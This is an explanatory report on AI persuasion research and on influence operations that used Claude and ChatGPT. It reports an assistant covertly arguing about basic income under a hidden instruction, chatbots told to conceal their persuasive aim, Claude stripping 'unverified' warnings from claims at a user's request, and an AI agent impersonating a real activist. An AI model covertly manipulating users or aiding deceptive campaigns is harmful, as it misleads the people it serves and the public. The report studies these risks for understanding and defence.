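*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) attributes the tie to boosts for the humans and handicaps for the AI. On this reading, the fair test lets the AI work at its natural speed, because a campaign that deploys a chatbot has no reason to slow it down.

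The argument for making AI and people debate at equal speed is that the contest should measure how well they argue rather than how fast they type. An AI that needs five times as many words to beat a debater has not shown better judgement about what to say.

The human persuaders also worked more slowly than they normally would. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text, and the persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. Professional text-message campaigners would normally have prepared paragraphs ready to send. Letting people use them might narrow the gap, though it would not help with objections they had not foreseen.

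The right test depends on the question. For an operator choosing between canvassers and a chatbot, the comparison at natural speed is more relevant, because speed is part of what the chatbot offers. The equal-speed test is more relevant to whether models understand people better than champion debaters do, and it does not support that idea. But even the slower AI matched some of the world's best debaters after those debaters had trained against it, which is a high standard for general-purpose models.

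### Getting people to act

Canvassers usually try to get people to act, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked with either a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The researchers told Claude to explain concretely what a donation achieves.

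Compared with a neutral conversation, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence, so Claude was more than three times as effective. The first version of the paper, from June 2026, put the multiple at nearly three. The multiple is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The 14.7 pence difference is more certain, with a plausible range of 11.3 to 18.1 pence. More people donated after talking to Claude, and those who donated gave more.

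Participants rated Claude as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. These ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced, but they count against the idea that the AI was more persuasive because it wore people down.

Linch objects that donations of less than a pound may reveal little about real giving. Giving away a bonus received minutes ago is much easier than signing up for a monthly payment. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, the earlier conversations, whether with the AI or the canvassers, had no detectable effect on how much they gave.

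In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg and colleagues had chatbots ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the welfare of pigs. Signing a petition is free but requires a name and an email address. The researchers told the chatbots not to reveal that they were trying to persuade anyone, and counted a signature only if the participant completed the form on a separate website.

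In September 2025, a persuasive conversation with an AI raised the share of participants who signed by 12.8 percentage points compared with a neutral one. In March 2026, with newer models and different prompts, the increase was 19.7 points. These experiments had no human persuaders, so they show that AI can get people to act, but not whether it does so better than people can.

They also show that changing minds and prompting action call for different methods. The 2026 experiment compared eight strategies. Facts about the issue were among the best ways to increase support for a petition, but the worst way to get signatures:

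| Strategy | Increase in signing (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All strategies combined, with the model choosing among them | 23.7 |
| Helping the person plan when and how to act | 21.2 |
| Building up from small commitments to a pledge | 20.6 |
| Giving facts about the issue | 16.2 |

The likely reason is that the two effects occur in different people. Opinions shifted mainly among participants who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who did, an effect political scientists call mobilisation. Someone who already supports pig welfare needs few further facts about pig farming, but may never have got round to signing anything.

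Hackenburg and colleagues go further and describe the effects on opinions and actions as uncorrelated. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. But with so few data points, a moderate correlation could easily go undetected, particularly since the strategies differed so little in how many signatures they produced. The weak performance of the issue facts is better evidence that the two effects have different causes.

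The throughput explanation fits the contests over opinion well, but if facts matter less for action, sheer volume may not be why Claude raised more money. Claude's facts, however, were about what a donation would achieve rather than the issue in general, and such facts may work differently. A fundraising contest with the AI slowed to human speed would help settle the matter, but the researchers slowed the AI only in the contest over opinions.

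### Beyond the chat window

All these contests took place in writing, which favors whoever writes faster. The debaters produced about 34 words a minute, including the time they spent reading and thinking, whereas people commonly speak at around 150. A person speaking aloud could make many more points in 14 minutes, and an AI would gain nothing by talking faster than people can listen. If the AI's lead in text comes mostly from writing more in the same time, much of that lead could disappear in speech.

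Being seen may help human persuaders less than one would expect. Hackenburg and colleagues cite one study in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, and another in which skilled, non-judgemental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. But neither study compared a person with an AI, and a canvasser on a doorstep can respond to a frown or hesitation that would not be visible in a text chat.

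The persuaders were also strangers to the people they wrote to. Much real persuasion happens between people who know each other, and a text message from a friend can be unusually effective. An AI that is more persuasive than a champion debater might still be less persuasive than a friend or relative. The experiments also did not include experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians, who might do better too.

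Participants did not know whether they were talking to a machine, and telling them could change the result in either direction. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a model wrote all the replies but some participants believed a person did. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade a machine. The topics included whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. On immigration, where people hold firmer views, Chen and colleagues' chatbot experiment found that the label made no difference.

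Nobody argued the other side in these conversations, either. In an election, a voter who has heard one campaign's 37 claims may hear the rival campaign's reply the next day, and a one-sided conversation cannot show how much of the effect would remain afterward. Belluzzo and colleagues did stage debates with an opponent, but they tested an older model and mainly asked who had argued better.

Finally, the participants had agreed to take part and were being paid. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the easy part and getting somebody's attention the hard part. Canvassers spend much of their working time trying to stop people who would rather walk on. The experiments gave both the AI and the canvassers willing listeners, so they could not measure the canvassers' skill at getting attention.

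## How often AI persuasion reaches people in everyday use

Experiments that pay people to talk to a chatbot ensure exposure to its message, so they measure only whether people accept it. Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with campaign advertising on both exposure and acceptance.

Chatbots from early 2025 were no more persuasive than videos among people who received the message. In one experiment, a three-minute video of a teacher describing undocumented students who could not afford college moved opinion by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved it by 0.36. In another, with 5,267 people, three issues and a newer Claude model, ordinary campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds were at least as persuasive as the chatbot. Later models have been more persuasive than a campaign video, but being more persuasive does not increase the number of people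 they reach.

On exposure, the researchers worked out what each lasting vote would cost by different routes. Paying people on Prolific came to $48 a vote. Advertising on Meta's platforms came to $74, or $53 with a $1 reward for having the conversation. They put an unskippable YouTube advertisement at $100:

Cost per vote = cost per view / lasting shift per view = $0.05 / 0.0005 = $100

The chatbot looks cheaper than the video only because Chen and colleagues again used the experts' lowest guess about how well the video works in real life. With the median guess, a vote gained through the video costs about $7, far less than one gained through the chatbot.

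AI would not need to be very persuasive to match conventional campaigning. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments in 2018 and found that contact from campaigns had minimal persuasive effects in general elections. In 2020, Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck reported that political advertisements had small effects across 59 experiments, regardless of the message or who saw it.

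Whoever runs an assistant that people already use for recipes and bills would not have to pay to reach them. The operator could simply add an instruction to the assistant, and Velez and colleagues tested what effect that would have.

### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

In the summer of 2026, the researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters, of whom 4,423 signed up to use an AI assistant. It was a fair substitute for a commercial one, with web search, voice and a phone app. It ran on the open-weight model DeepSeek V3.2 or, if the user chose it, Claude Sonnet 5. New users could import a file of preferences from their usual assistant. Over the first four weeks, users' average trust in the platform rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

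In August the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. For 1,422 people, the assistant received a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income. Another 1,106 kept the ordinary assistant. The remaining 632 also kept it, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income with a chatbot inside a survey at the end. Everyone could earn $4 a week for having at least ten conversations.

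The hidden instruction allowed the assistant to mention basic income at most once per chat, in a sentence or two, and only when the conversation had already turned to something like jobs, taxes or automation. A second model checked the results and cut closing paragraphs that seemed forced. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it bears on many everyday subjects. It is also a policy that AI companies might want to promote.

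Even so, the assistant had few opportunities to mention basic income, and after five weeks it had done so with only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then put an economics story in every user's daily news digest and added suggested economic questions to the home page. By the end the share had risen to 60%, which they estimate would otherwise have taken another 11 weeks. The assistant raised the subject in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

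The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 SD, or 0.05 points on the five-point scale, about a tenth of the open conversation's 0.36 SD. On the ballot version of the question, which proposed paying every adult $1,500 a month, the covert arguments produced a shift of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the open conversation. The covert effect is uncertain, with a plausible range of zero to 0.069 SD, and of −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points on the ballot question. Weekly surveys during the experiment showed no detectable effect and no upward trend, so repetition does not seem to have gradually increased the effect.

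### The effect on the people it reached

The obvious explanation is that the message was rare, and some arithmetic can test it. The 0.034 is an intent-to-treat effect, so it includes people with whom the assistant never argued. Assuming that the instruction had no effect on people who did not receive an argument, the effect on those who did is:

Effect per person reached = average effect / increase in the share reached = 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

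In the group with the instruction, the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side rose by 0.51, or 51 percentage points. This is lower than the 60% who saw a mention because some mentions did not clearly take that side. Using unrounded figures, Velez and colleagues report 0.068 SD, with a plausible range from zero to 0.136.

The open conversation had an effect of 0.36 SD, roughly ten times that of the covert arguments. The covert arguments reached only 51% of the group, but if reach were the only difference, they would have moved the group by 0.36 × 0.51, or about 0.18 SD, five times as much as they did. Among the people they reached, the covert arguments had about a fifth of the open conversation's effect, and limited reach does not explain that gap.

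### Why the arguments were weak

Both models were persuasive when the researchers tested them on Prolific before the launch. In open conversations about basic income, DeepSeek moved opinion by 0.56 SD and Claude by 0.82 SD. These effects are well above the 0.36 SD among voters in the main experiment, perhaps because people on survey sites are easier to persuade. Chen and colleagues also found that people on Prolific were more willing to engage with their chatbot than people who came through Meta.

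Secrecy does not seem to be the problem either, since the assistant persuaded people despite a hidden motive when the conversation was about the subject in question. In a pilot in July, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. It had a hidden instruction to argue to some of them that social media is good for mental health, and it gave the others a balanced account. The covert advocacy moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations compared with the balanced account. The effect was 0.10 standard deviations three weeks later and too small to detect after nine weeks.

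In the main experiment, the sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. The people the assistant covertly argued with had between two and three such conversations on average over eight weeks. In total they read perhaps two-thirds as much argument as the other group read in one sitting, but their views moved only a fifth as far, so brevity can't fully explain the difference. A few asides spread over two months seem to persuade less than a single conversation. They also give the assistant little chance to answer people's objections.

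Some of the effect had probably faded before anyone measured it. The researchers surveyed people immediately after the open conversation, whereas a covert remark could have been weeks old. They looked separately at the 24% of respondents whose chats had offered an opening for basic income in the day before the final survey:

| People compared | Effect on opinion (SD) | Share of the open conversation's effect |
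|---|---|---|
| Everyone with the covert instruction | 0.034 | 9% |
| Per person reached | 0.068 | 19% |
| Per person reached, with an opening in the last day | 0.14 | 39% |
| Everyone assigned to the open conversation | 0.36 | 100% |

On these figures, fading roughly halves the effect per person reached, and the shortness and setting of the remarks account for the rest of the reduction. The third row is only suggestive, because Velez and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the main results, and because people who discuss money or work just before a survey may differ from those who don't.

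Distraction is the hardest of these explanations to test. Someone who asks for help with a resignation letter may skim past a remark about government payments, while participants in the social media pilot had come to talk about social media. The comparison fits the idea that attention matters, but the pilot also differed in its subject, the length of the arguments and the time between conversation and survey.

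The researchers also tested whether more frequent exposure moved opinions further. They replayed each participant's earlier conversations to predict how many openings the assistant would get to persuade them. The third with the most predicted openings went on to have an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the lowest third, and their opinions moved no further. But the main effect is so small that the test could easily have missed a real difference between the groups.

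### What users noticed

People in the covert group were more likely than those with the ordinary assistant to say that their assistant felt biased (by 0.12 SD) and that it was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by 0.11 SD in each case, which is about 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

Neither their trust in the platform nor the number of messages they sent fell detectably. The message count offers an operator little reassurance, because the researchers were paying participants for ten conversations a week, while a commercial assistant's users can leave whenever they like. However, the consent form had warned participants that they might see persuasive information, which may have made them more watchful than ordinary customers.

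The open conversation aroused far more suspicion. People rated it 1.55 SD higher than a neutral chat for trying to persuade them. In both versions, perceived persuasion rose about four times as much as opinions shifted. By this rough measure, hiding the motive did not change opinions any more for a given amount of suspicion.

Arguing harder would probably also make the assistant less pleasant to use. The researchers took 437 opening messages from covert conversations and generated new replies under the openly persuasive instruction. They scored the original and new replies with a reward model trained to predict which replies people prefer. The covert replies scored 0.41 SD higher. When the open instruction led the assistant to bring up basic income, the gap was 0.76 SD.

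### What a determined operator could do

Velez and colleagues tested covert persuasion under conditions more favourable than those of ordinary life. They chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to change, and they expect smaller effects on polarised issues or in a prominent election. They also paid people to keep chatting and added features to steer them towards economics. Without these payments and features, the assistant would have reached fewer people.

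However, a company willing to take more risks could persuade users more effectively than the researchers did. It could loosen the instruction or use post-training to make the model more persuasive, neither of which the experiment tried. It could also have the assistant draw on slanted sources, so that the bias is in the material it retrieves instead of in an aside. The company's users might also have relied on its product for years, while the participants had used theirs for a month.

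One issue also doesn't represent the whole of politics. An operator could give an assistant a general lean to the left or right, which would create opportunities for persuasion in many more conversations. Velez and colleagues reply that outside auditors would also have many more chances to detect such a lean.

The participants were unusual too. Fewer than one in a thousand invited voters signed up, and those in the experiment were more Democratic and more likely to vote than registered voters in the three states. People who accept such an invitation may be more comfortable with AI than most, though it isn't clear whether that makes them easier or harder to persuade.

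### How often people bring up politics

A covert operator would have the most opportunities with people who raise politics themselves. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 US conversations with Claude from one week in late September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues in the broadest sense, which includes following the news and dealing with government services. Only 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. Anthropic produces such figures by having Claude read a sample of conversations and answer a fixed set of questions about each.

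Velez and colleagues found a similar level on their own platform, where about 0.7% of conversations during the eight weeks concerned the midterms. Immigration came up in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%, compared with 1.8% for economic problems. A covert persuader would therefore have had even fewer opportunities on most contested issues than it had with basic income.

*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis of a different Anthropic dataset, puts politics at about half a percent of US conversations, close to the share for home furnishing. Only 3% of these political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. The paper's category is evidently narrower than the one behind the 5.75% figure.

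At the September rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would discuss elections about once every 20 weeks and ask how to vote about once every 19 years. Real use is much more uneven, since some people talk about politics constantly and many never do.

Political use of AI also varies over time. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10% of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, and more than 5% were about elections or voting, which was ten times the September share. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. But in judicial races, ballot measures and other contests with little publicity, they were much more likely to ask for help weighing the options or choosing.

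NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. The chatbot said it shouldn't tell him how to vote, but offered to compare candidates by criteria he chose. Other voters told NPR they used chatbots for lower-level offices that get little news coverage. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports on Mia Taylor, a Los Angeles voter who photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude declined at first, but when she asked instead for well-regarded progressive groups and strategic options, it linked her to voter guides.

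These anecdotes cannot show how common the practice is, but they describe a different situation from the experiment. Johnson and Taylor had raised the subject, wanted guidance and were paying attention to the answer. They may also have had no firm opinion about obscure contests. Persuasion by chatbots is usually limited by exposure, but here voters ask for the advice themselves, and they probably accept it more readily than they would in a presidential race. A slanted answer about a judicial race could therefore have a much larger effect than a passing remark about basic income, though Velez and colleagues did not test such a case.

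Most voters use assistants that have not been instructed to persuade anyone. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models have distinct political leanings but detected no effect on political attitudes from everyday use. A balanced conversation did not shift attitudes either. Attitudes did shift when the experimenters told the model to advocate a position, and they shifted more when the instruction was stronger.

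### Small shifts and close elections

Velez and colleagues point out that the covert effect was about the size of a campaign advertisement's effect on how favourably people view a candidate. Campaigns spend a great deal on effects that small. An operator with millions of users could produce one by adding a paragraph to the system prompt, though it might lose customers if they noticed.

Suppose a state has 5 million voters, a million of whom use the same assistant, and its operator secretly favours one candidate. If half of those users prefer the rival, and the assistant's covert arguments win over one in a hundred of those who prefer the rival, 5,000 people switch sides and the margin moves by 10,000 votes, or 0.2 percentage points. Very few elections are that close, but in 2000 George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes.

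This calculation assumes conditions that favor the operator. It uses the one-point shift from an experiment with paid users on an easier subject for persuasion, and the true shift there may have been zero. A rival company could also tilt its own assistant in the opposite direction. Still, as Velez and colleagues note, the experiment does not rule out an effect large enough to matter in the closest races.

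Growing use of chatbots could change how often AI persuasion reaches people. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* reports that election-related activity made up less than 0.5% of use for most of the year and just over 1% in the weeks before the vote. The 5% on Election Day in 2026 covers a single day and only the consumer product, so it is not strictly comparable with the 2024 figures. But the number of people involved has clearly grown, since more people used Claude during the 2026 midterms than during any earlier US election. NPR cites a Pew Research Center survey in which about half of American adults reported using chatbots.

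The timing of that growth also matters because most political persuasion by chatbots fades within weeks. This limits what an operator can gain in the spring or summer before an election, but people who ask about their ballot on Election Day may vote within hours, before the effect fades.

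## How influence operations use AI, stage by stage

Somebody who does not control a popular assistant has to reach voters in other ways, such as through fake accounts, an invented newspaper or a friendly radio station. Such an influence operation works much like an advertising campaign. A client commissions it, and a planner chooses the message and the audience. Other people then set up the accounts and outlets, write the material, spread it and report back to the client. Language models now help at every stage, but much more at some than at others.

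Most of the evidence comes from the companies whose models the operators used. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes nine operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and OpenAI published more cases in June, August and October. These companies can see plans and internal memos that outsiders rarely read, but Anthropic cannot see what happens to the material after it leaves Claude. The cases are also unrepresentative, because Anthropic picked its most notable and novel ones, and operators who run an open-weight model on their own machines do not appear in its records.

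Five of Anthropic's cases show how varied the work can be:

| Operation | Who ran it, according to Anthropic | Main uses of Claude |
|---|---|---|
| About 70 fake news sites | LKM Company, a French advertising agency | Writing and rewriting articles |
| Malaysian election platform | A business linked to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company | Building software to target voters and run fake accounts |
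| Russian state-media newsdesks | Four people supplying outlets such as Sputnik and RT | Translating, rewriting and captioning news |
| Radio in the Central African Republic | A Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital | Scripts, posts, contracts and staff assessments |
| Iranian planning offices | Three state propaganda institutions | Campaign plans, manuals and target lists |

### Commissioning

LKM Company's sites took different political sides in different countries, so Anthropic inferred that the agency worked for whoever was paying. Anthropic could not identify any client, but some signs pointed to customers with a stake in the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC) and Rwanda. It found no evidence that a government directed the work.

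Anthropic calls this business "influence-as-a-service". The client gets skills it lacks and can deny involvement if the operation is exposed. Firms in the trade often also do ordinary marketing. OpenAI (2025) reported that the people behind the Stop News operation also made advertisements for what looked like Russian companies, including unlicensed gambling sites. Anthropic found one person in Kenya using the same template to praise a minister and to promote retail brands.

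The Malaysian platform sold access to software instead of finished articles. The people behind it presented it publicly as a tool against disinformation, but their own documents advertised it as a "military-grade" system for political operations. They also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, but Anthropic found no sign that they got one.

Governments are among the customers of companies that run influence operations. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts that posed as Americans and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. The operators probably belonged to the social media team of a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. Other states run their own operations, as the Iranian institutions did.

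Models contribute little to selling influence operations. GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) mentions a Chinese operation that used ChatGPT to write marketing material about its own work, but people still have to find clients and work out what those clients want said. Cheaper writing and programming might let firms that sell these operations charge less and take on smaller clients, but this is a guess because the clients' payments are not public.

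### Planning

The Iranian institutions used Claude for paperwork that Anthropic judged would otherwise have needed a fully staffed office. They were preparing what they called a "soft war", a non-military effort to shape opinion at home and abroad. Claude produced campaign plans, doctrine manuals, sets of personas and timetables for spreading material. It also drew up plans for the Supreme Leader's funeral and a nine-part portfolio of international influence work for the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, part of a government ministry.

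In Bangui, the planning involved managing staff. The Russian speaker who directed daily content for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Wagner mercenary group set up in 2017, used Claude to write job descriptions and employment contracts. The contracts required loyalty to the president of the Central African Republic and to "Russia and its contingent". Claude also helped write criteria for scoring the staff's articles, and then recommended which employees to keep and which to dismiss.

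The paperwork gave the radio station's foreign manager more control over what local journalists wrote, because employees could lose their jobs over a low score. In general, though, such documents are easy to overrate, since writing a manual does not win an audience and officials may want an impressive plan for its own sake.

People chose the aims in every case where the records show who did. The operator in Kenya had settled the political messages before using Claude. In Bangui, the repeated templates and standing instructions suggest that most of the planning had happened elsewhere. An operator whom Anthropic linked with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates worked against the Muslim Brotherhood, and wrote the mission into a master file that Claude received in hundreds of sessions. The operator therefore didn't have to explain the campaign each time, and its message stayed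 consistent.

### Audience research

The operators of the Malaysian platform used Claude to build a system that combined census data, election results and millions of voter records, then sorted all 222 parliamentary constituencies by their sensitivities over race, religion and royalty. The platform attempted to do in software much the same work that pollsters and analysts do when a party hires them to find out which issues divide a district.

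LKM Company seems to have relied on much cruder research, choosing a country and a political slant for each site. Its main targets were the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

Research on individuals can be much more intrusive. Anthropic linked one operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition movement. The operators collected material from over 500 social media channels and profiled people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, political alignment and arrest history. They also had Claude analyse about 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people. A human team could have done this, but one person reading a message a minute would need more than 20 working weeks to read them all.

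The British chatbot experiments suggest that such detail may do little to make the messages more persuasive. It is more useful for deciding which quarrel to inflame or whom to approach, and using it to decide whom to approach can endanger people even if no one changes their mind. The operator linked to the Emirates compiled files on 18 members of the European Parliament, on journalists, and on UN investigators who had criticised the Emirates' conduct in Sudan.

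### Personas and outlets

Once an operation has a message and an audience, it needs a plausible messenger. LKM Company registered the domains for its roughly 70 sites within ten weeks in mid-2025 and hosted the sites together. Each site looked like an independent local news outlet, with articles credited to invented journalists and a matching X account. More than 250 other X accounts, many with AI-generated faces, were available to comment on and share the articles.

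Models can cheaply produce the names, biographies, portraits and house style for such a network, work the St Petersburg troll farm had to pay people to do. Campaigns aimed at domestic audiences use the same tools. The New York Times counted at least 304 AI-generated pro-Trump influencers on TikTok in the run-up to the 2026 midterms, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated influencers flood social media with pro-Trump content ahead of midterms*.

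Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* (2026) describes a news site persona that contacted people as well as publishing. The persona, a reporter called Michael Chen, emailed the advocacy group Encode for comment on an AI bill in Tennessee and offered only a written interview. Model Republic found no public trace of a Michael Chen at the site and concluded that he was a bot. It alleges that the site has links to Targeted Victory, a consultancy central to OpenAI's political spending.

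The most elaborate fronts use AI less than one might expect. The International Burke Institute presented itself as a community of experts based in Israel, and its website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) traced its promotion to ChatGPT users who were very likely in Russia. They used ChatGPT to write social media posts advertising the institute's articles, as well as replies inviting Substack users to follow it. They also used it to make logos for a dozen Telegram channels, some of which shared the institute's posts.

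But ChatGPT did not write the articles. OpenAI checked 36 of them and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. One, on migration, carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food chemistry. ChatGPT also did not write the reports based on the institute's "sovereignty index", which flattered Russia. One of the listed authors learned of the website only when Fortune (2026) contacted her, and two of the listed experts had died before the institute was founded. The institute maintains that it is a legitimate think tank. OpenAI could not determine how the Russian users were connected to a few people in Israel who seem to have represented the institute at conferences.

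Stealing a real scholar's work gave the site a reputation that readers could look up, which a model could not easily invent. The MEK-linked operation stole a real activist's whole identity. Its members had an AI agent read about 8,400 of the activist's Telegram posts and then hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account.

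### Content

Writing is where models replace the most labour. LKM Company published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, or roughly 127 for each site. It wrote some from scratch and based others on real journalism, using a standard process:

1. The agency's system gave Claude a news story, often by a legitimate journalist, and specified a country and a political angle.
2. Claude rewrote the story to suit them, within exact length limits and with three or four links to other articles on the site. The links were meant to raise the site's position in search results.
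3. The text came back in a fixed format, so software could publish it without anyone laying out a page.
4. The same story could go through again with the opposite angle, for a different audience.

If the source were a dull report that a government had signed a mining contract, one site might tell its readers that the government had secured the nation's future, while another might tell a different audience that the government had sold the country's wealth to foreigners. The agency also added politics to stories that had none, and moved local stories to unrelated countries without their original context.

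Only 318 of the articles, or under 4%, were about the DRC, although Anthropic considered this a heavy focus and saw it as a clue to who was paying. The rest may have served other clients or been meant to make the sites look like working newspapers. Real local papers print a lot of material that nobody paid to slant, and a model can produce that sort of filler for very little money.

The users in the Russian state-media cases already had editors and an audience, so they did not need to invent a newsroom. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to turn Romanian and Moldovan news, polling data and opposition posts into Russian-language articles. A contractor used it to rewrite material from Telegram in Latin American Spanish for Sputnik's service in that region. An employee of a state outlet used it for screen captions, voiceover scripts and news tickers. With Claude doing a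 sub-editor's work, one employee could produce far more than before.

In one low-budget operation, a single person in rural Bangladesh wrote a program that requested fabricated news in batches of 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 descriptions of images to generate. Anthropic found 1,500 headlines and 300 stories. The stories supported the Awami League, which lost power in 2024, though Anthropic found no proof that the party was involved. The operator wanted the stories to be simple "so even village people understand", and used them in livestreams for supporters who read little.

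Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* notes that AI-enabled operations vary in sophistication and that some rely mainly on low-quality, provocative material in bulk. For some foreign operators, fluency is a more important gain than volume. An article about Germany on the Burke Institute's site referred to the "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for traffic light, and Germans call a coalition of red, yellow and green parties a traffic-light coalition. The mistake, which probably came from machine translation, would have puzzled German readers. The operators' ChatGPT-generated posts came with an instruction to remove signs that the author was Russian.

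Fluency also helped an Iranian operation that OpenAI named "Bogus Bylines", which used ChatGPT to polish long articles attributed to seven invented journalists. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR (*OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, 2026) that a few years ago such an operation would have struggled much more to get into legitimate outlets.

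### Making one source look like several

People reasonably trust a claim more when several sources report it separately. Suppose an outlet that checks a false story fails to catch the error one time in ten. If three outlets check it independently, all three will miss the error only one time in a thousand. But if two of them copy the first, all three will print the false story one time in ten, and a reader who doesn't know about the copying will be far too confident in it.

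Operations exploit this by laundering attribution, which means hiding where a claim came from, often to make one source look like several. The simplest method is to remove a label, as the Malaysian platform did when its site Malaysia Pulse republished articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned media as though they were independent Malaysian reporting. The former Sputnik Moldova editor's articles appeared on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and on the Russian agency RIA Novosti, and a network of other outlets then repeated them, so a single story seemed to have several confirmations. The former editor also spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the parliamentary election of September 2025.

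Influence operations can hide how uncertain a claim is as well as where it came from. In one of the state-media cases, Claude marked some claims as unverified, and the user told it to remove the warnings and present everything as confirmed.

Operators also exploit the credibility of real institutions. During the 2026 war with the United States and Israel, one Iranian operation attributed false claims to Western research institutes, including RAND and Brookings. The operator linked to the Emirates impersonated a Sudanese human rights group and wrote complete testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. Neither speech mentioned the Emirates. According to Anthropic, the operator wanted material that served a party to the war in Sudan to look like testimony from independent local witnesses.

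The most convincing intermediaries are real people who don't know whom they are helping. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) calls its Russian case "Dark Clark". Antoniuk (2026) explains in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators used a fabricated identity to control a body called the Social Research Center. They hired people in Latin America to do its research, apparently without mentioning Russia. Much of what the centre published was those employees' own honest work.

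The same operators said they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported on one event. A Polish news report followed, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on Bandera's supporters, according to NPR. By then the story no longer depended on a fake account, because the school event and the reactions to it were real.

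These practices predate language models. Lawfare describes news sites sponsored by the US military's Central Command. The sites usually acknowledged the sponsor on their "About" pages, but not in the social media posts through which most readers found them. This was more candid than denying the sponsor, but many readers would still have missed the acknowledgement. Language models make it cheaper to disguise a copied story. Rewording a story for another outlet or translating it used to require a writer or translator, and careless work left obvious duplicates.

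On September 11, 2025, LKM Company's sites published almost identical articles about the DRC and Rwanda within three minutes of one another, which helped Anthropic recognise the coordination.

### Distribution

A model can write an article for a few cents, but operators still have to get people to read it. Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's lead investigator, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI had not solved propagandists' main problem, which was getting their material in front of people in a credible way. All the operations OpenAI had disrupted by then mixed AI-generated content with human work. The 2026 cases mostly support Nimmo's view, because the operators who got furthest already had a channel or persuaded someone else to provide one.

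LKM Company tried to build its own distribution channel by using the commenting accounts to share links to its sites. The accounts appeared in clusters, and Anthropic found little sign of an audience beyond them. The operators behind the data-centre posts similarly added links to legitimate news about electricity prices, hoping to join an argument Americans were already having.

The radio operation started with a transmitter, and Radio Lengo Songo broadcast its material daily on FM. Its managers also got some of the material onto the national broadcaster by offering places on a Russian training programme for journalists. A model can draft the contract for such an exchange, but somebody with local contacts has to arrange it. In Mashhad, in north-eastern Iran, dozens of activists repackaged public reports from the security services under personas with no visible link to those services. The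 network then paid for promotion across more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms.

"Bogus Bylines" placed its articles in outlets run by other people. Its operators used ChatGPT to polish the articles and write pitches to editors, and OpenAI found almost 100 pieces published or republished at about a dozen outlets. Pitching is a part of distribution that models do well because it consists of writing. Editors still decided what to print, except on sites such as the community section of Daily Kos, where anyone can post without prior review.

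Models also write the software that spreads material. The Chinese contractor's staff asked ChatGPT for code to log in to several platforms and manage interactions there. In Malaysia, Claude helped build the system that controlled about a thousand fake accounts on X.

### Reporting to the client

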